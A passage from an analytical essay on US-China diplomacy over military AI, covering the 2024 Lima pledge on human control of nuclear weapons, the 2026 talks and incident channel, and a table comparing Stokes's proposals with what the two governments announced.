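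On this evidence the agreement may have reduced theft for a time, and China later broke it, so it is a poor example of an agreement that constrains the United States. Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues (2015), in *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, observed that Beijing seemed to be accepting, for the first time, a distinction that Washington already drew between spying for security and stealing for business. By its own account, the United States therefore gave up nothing, but it may have lost leverage. Three weeks after the summit Obama had still not sanctioned anyone under his new order, and if Xi made the promise to avoid sanctions, he gained a real benefit from a promise he could later ignore.

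Stokes and Remler reject the charge that talks would constrain the United States more than China. They say Washington already has a policy on military AI, so its diplomats can promote responsible behaviour without limiting American capabilities. That argument holds as long as the talks stay within existing policy, as the 2015 cyber agreement did, but it does not show that a Chinese promise would be worth having. Security companies could then count break-ins on American networks, and Obama had sanctions ready. Outsiders have no comparable way to count violations inside a PLA command centre, and Stokes and Remler do not name a penalty for them.

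### What the disagreement turns on

Flournoy's account complicates the idea that both sides want to avoid accidents. Suppose American ships make 100 risky patrols a year near China, each with one chance in 1,000 of causing a crisis. A new safety procedure halves the danger of each patrol, and the US Navy doubles the number of patrols because it feels safer. The yearly risk of a crisis stays the same, and China now has twice as many American patrols off its coast. A Chinese admiral could dread an accidental war and still reject the procedure. This objection does not always prevent agreement, since Beijing accepted some rules of this kind in 2014 and 2015, but Stokes and Remler do not address it.

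Cooperation on cyberattacks has a similar problem. Another ChinaFile contributor reports that Mythos made the Chinese worry about their defences but also made them keener to build offensive tools. Preventing biological terrorism is the clearest common interest, and on that basis alone it probably has a better claim than military AI to come first. The case for military AI is stronger if the aim is to prevent a war between the United States and China. The subjects also overlap, since a Chinese contribution published by CISS, Tsinghua University's security studies centre, warns that one government could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

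The evidence on candour partly supports Depp. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that officials may be unable to speak as openly as the experts in unofficial talks. In Xiao and Zhu's *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, Chinese participants describe how experts in such talks worked through scenarios involving autonomous weapons and AI models that advise commanders. The experts agreed on 25 terms but could not settle the difference between "autonomy" and "intelligence". So Americans and Chinese can discuss military AI in some detail, at least in unofficial talks.

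Civilian testing has become less open since Depp wrote. A US executive order of June 2026 began building a classified process for evaluating the cyber abilities of AI models, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Singer, who wants testing to come first, would forbid each side to explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data. Leaving out defence ministries may not make talks easier either, since the delegations in Geneva talked past each other even though neither side listed one. Godek and Elmgren would avoid choosing between military and civilian AI by covering both kinds of incidents in one dialogue, with separate subgroups, and adapting existing defence channels for the military incidents.

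MacCarthy and Schonander see the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons as a model for promises that nobody can verify. They argue that each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge, and that the two negotiated only when and how to announce it. Such a promise needs no inspectors, but it also changes little. A working rule, such as confirming an AI warning with a second sensor, might change what the PLA does, but Americans could not tell whether Chinese officers obeyed it. A rule for drone ships would be easier to check, because American crews could see many of the violations themselves.

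## What the talks produced, in his judgement and on the record

The main result of the Biden administration's AI diplomacy with China was a sentence affirming the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi agreed to it on 16 November 2024, a year after Woodside, when they met during a Pacific economic summit in Lima. They also said that militaries should weigh the risks of AI and develop it prudently and responsibly. Stokes has since co-written three works on the subject, and much of what he asks for in them is detail that the Lima statement lacks.

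### The Lima statement

Even sympathetic readers describe the nuclear sentence differently. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, takes it to mean that AI must never replace human judgement in the "authorization or execution" of a nuclear launch. In their CNAS article of May 2026, Stokes and Remler write that humans will always make the "final decision". A president could order a strike and software could then select the missiles, assign the targets and transmit the commands with nobody checking its work. That would meet Stokes and Remler's standard, because a human made the final decision, but not Shanahan's, because software took over the execution.

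The statement does not define "human control" either. A leader might switch on an automatic retaliation system in peacetime and claim that a person had made the decision in advance, and the wording doesn't settle whether that counts. The statement also doesn't restrict AI systems that advise leaders, and the Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* (2024) warned that AI models tend to suggest using nuclear weapons in war games. The same article, published within a week of the summit, pointed out that the statement was not binding and that a formal agreement might never follow. Biden and Xi set up no inspections and no procedure for raising a suspected breach.

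It is hard to tell how much of this came from Geneva. The White House described the leaders' general language on AI safety in Lima as building on the two governments' AI dialogue, whose only formal session was the one in Geneva. But neither readout from Geneva mentions nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of unofficial talks that Brookings convened with Tsinghua University. Brookings is praising its own project, but the timing supports its claim, since those talks began well before Woodside. Stokes and Remler credit "a year of grinding diplomacy" between the two summits, without singling out Geneva. That seems the safest reading. The experts had made the idea familiar, American officials had pressed for it, and Geneva was probably one occasion among several.

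### What Stokes made of it

Three months after Lima, Stokes published CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) with Colin Kahl of Stanford University, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Nicholas Lokker. It examines how AI affects nuclear weapons in the rivalry among the United States, China and Russia. The four authors look for danger in nuclear command and communications, in the balance between nuclear forces, and in conventional systems whose use of AI could draw nuclear forces into a fight. They argue that the degree of danger depends on the role humans play, whether an AI system is a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attack or defence.

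By that scheme, the Lima agreement covered little. Apart from its general call for prudence, it deals only with the role of humans in nuclear command. If China relied on one AI model to tell an incoming missile from a satellite launch, its leaders could keep the promise they made in Lima and still fire on a false alarm, because everything they knew came from that model. Or, in a conventional war, an American AI system could attack a Chinese network that carries orders for both conventional and nuclear missiles. Beijing might conclude that a first strike on its arsenal had begun, even though AI had played no part in any nuclear decision.

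The authors therefore wanted Washington to write policy and technical criteria for human involvement in "all nuclear-related processes", not only the launch. They also recommended a broad set of arrangements with China and Russia for reducing risks and managing crises, but expected difficulty because American relations with both countries were deteriorating while Beijing and Moscow were coordinating more closely. This is the only one of the report's eight recommendations that names China and Russia as partners. Washington could carry out several of the others by itself, including writing the criteria and taking AI into account when it reviews its own arsenal, so a good part of the programme could have gone ahead even if Beijing had refused to take part.

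Stokes was more hopeful about Beijing's interest in November 2025, after Trump and Xi had met in South Korea. With his CNAS colleagues Paul Scharre and Josh Wallin, he argued in *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*, published in Breaking Defense, that Beijing wants to discuss AI because it can help write the rules from the start, as it could not in the early years of the United Nations or in Cold War arms control. American veterans of Geneva had complained about a different motive, getting the chip controls lifted. China may well have both motives. If its desire for a founding role is strong enough, Washington has something to offer without loosening those controls.

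They thought Trump and Xi should first bring other nuclear powers into the agreement on human control. France and Britain had already issued similar statements, so Russia was the only one of the five nuclear powers recognised by the nuclear non-proliferation treaty that had not. Beijing probably has more influence over Moscow than Washington does. They also suggested that the two leaders tell their governments to work out the details of "implementation and verification", but did not explain how anyone would verify such a pledge, which is the hardest part of the proposal.

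In 2024 Stokes had wanted to exchange some information about testing with China. In this later article, he and his co-authors wanted the State Department to build on the American-led declaration on military AI and share with other partners ways of making sure that AI-enabled weapons perform as designed. With China, they concentrated on nuclear weapons.

His clearest verdict on the talks came six months later, in the article with Remler. The nuclear pledge had taken a year to get, and officials had still not begun working out what it required. In South Korea the Chinese had raised AI as a general area for cooperation, but the leaders did not discuss it in depth and no further talks followed. Stokes and Remler did not conclude that the effort had failed, and they told Trump he could go "much further". They asked again for talks on implementation, this time without mentioning verification. They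 wrote that, at best, "talks can help prevent AI from precipitating crises" and help leaders stop a slide into conflict. The word "grinding" reflects Remler's experience in Geneva, which also gives him a stake in how people remember that year.

### The talks of 2026

Stokes and Remler wrote shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing, where, Chow reports, the two governments agreed to launch new talks on AI safety. The first session took place in September, during the eighth round of US-China trade consultations in the United States. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesman for China's commerce ministry listed tariff cuts, a trade council and an investment council among the subjects of the round. He reported the AI dialogue in one sentence, without describing its contents, and said the two sides would follow up through the same trade mechanism.

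Diplomats had led the Chinese side in Geneva, but by 2026 economic officials largely handled the subject, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent speaking for the Americans. This arrangement had some merit, since the trade consultations had reached an eighth round, while the Geneva dialogue never reached a second. But it also put AI safety beside tariffs, so either government could hold up one to get its way on the other, and it brought the talks no closer to involving the two militaries.

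Xi visited the White House later that month. He and Trump agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed on a continuing dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and said it would meet by November. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

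In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and said each would be able to alert the other directly to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Such a channel depends on both. If an American company's model broke into a Chinese power company's computers, someone in Washington would have to judge the incident serious enough to report, and someone in Beijing would have to receive the message and believe it.

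Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. His remarks, reported in AsiaOne's Reuters story *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), contain at least two different rules. The first is that humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and the second is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A ship's defensive gun that automatically fires at an incoming missile would break the first rule but probably not the second. A human can also be "involved" without making the decision.

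Xinhua's account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention a military pledge. In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and ensure AI "always remains under human control". This is compatible with what Bessent said but much vaguer, so the strongest claim about Shenzhen rests on one American official's television interview. Over a week later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

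At Woodside, the Americans spoke of risk while the Chinese listed AI among subjects for cooperation. In Shenzhen, according to Xinhua, Xi spoke of security risks and Trump listed "super intelligence" with farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. The Chinese were willing to publish a concern about safety that they had left out in 2023, though a few sentences in a readout cannot prove that Beijing's priorities have changed.

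They also left out the chip controls, which the US Commerce Department had tightened three days before the meeting, partly to stop Chinese users from renting computing power in overseas data centres. Unlike the Chinese readout from Geneva, Xinhua's account contains no protest against such measures, only a general call to address each other's economic concerns. Xi may have complained in private. Even so, the two governments discussed AI safety in the same week as a new American restriction, the combination Stokes had recommended since 2024.

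It is less clear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, but neither his remarks afterwards nor Xinhua's account describes a session. On 24 November, a caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave November as the date of the next session. Abiri suggested that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

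### His proposals and the results

Stokes and Remler wrote their assessment before any of the 2026 agreements. The table compares Stokes's proposals with what the two governments had announced by late November 2026.

| Proposal | What the governments announced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Affirm human control of nuclear use | Biden and Xi did so in Lima | Adopted |
| Work out what that principle requires in practice | Nothing specific | Untouched |
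| Bring other nuclear powers into the pledge | No joint effort; France and Britain had issued their own statements | Untouched |
| Agree on a risk hierarchy | Nothing | Untouched |
| Exchange selected information about testing military AI | An expected exchange on testing advanced models before release | Partly adopted |
| Extend the talks to conventional weapons | A pledge on major military operations, according to Bessent | Partly adopted |
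| Have the two militaries develop norms for using AI | Faster work on military crisis communications, with no stated link to AI | Partly adopted |
| Find ways to tell accidents from intended attacks | A channel for AI incidents, with no published procedure | Partly adopted |

The entry on testing is generous, because Bessent was talking about testing advanced models before their release, and those are mostly the products of commercial laboratories. A good test of whether a chatbot will help someone attack a power grid is of little use to a navy that needs to know whether its drone ship will hold course when the satellite signal fails. Some habits may carry over, such as testing a system under conditions its designers did not expect. But the agenda is closer to the ones Depp and Singer proposed than to Stokes's.

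The incident channel could matter more to him. Bessent's description would fit a warning that a model had malfunctioned, and the work on military crisis communications would fit a call between two navies after a collision. An accident caused by a warship's software, such as the drone ship veering into a Chinese frigate, could go through either channel, or through neither if each set of officials assumes it is the other's job. The governments could fix this fairly easily by naming the offices responsible and saying which accidents count, the sort of detail Stokes wanted working-level officials to settle.

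Those officials have not yet produced a military agreement. The Geneva delegations included no one from a defence ministry, and the 2026 dialogue began among trade negotiators. Both times the presidents made the promise about military AI, first in Lima and then, if Bessent's account is right, in Shenzhen. Leaders can agree to a principle quickly because it requires little work from anyone below them. Deciding how a crew should confirm a warning, or which signal a disabled drone should send, requires officers who know the equipment and have permission to discuss it with a rival.

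Stokes and Remler proposed that Trump and Xi order their militaries to fill in such details through the revived military-to-military talks. In Shenzhen the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for what Xi calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and the plan could include such an order. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
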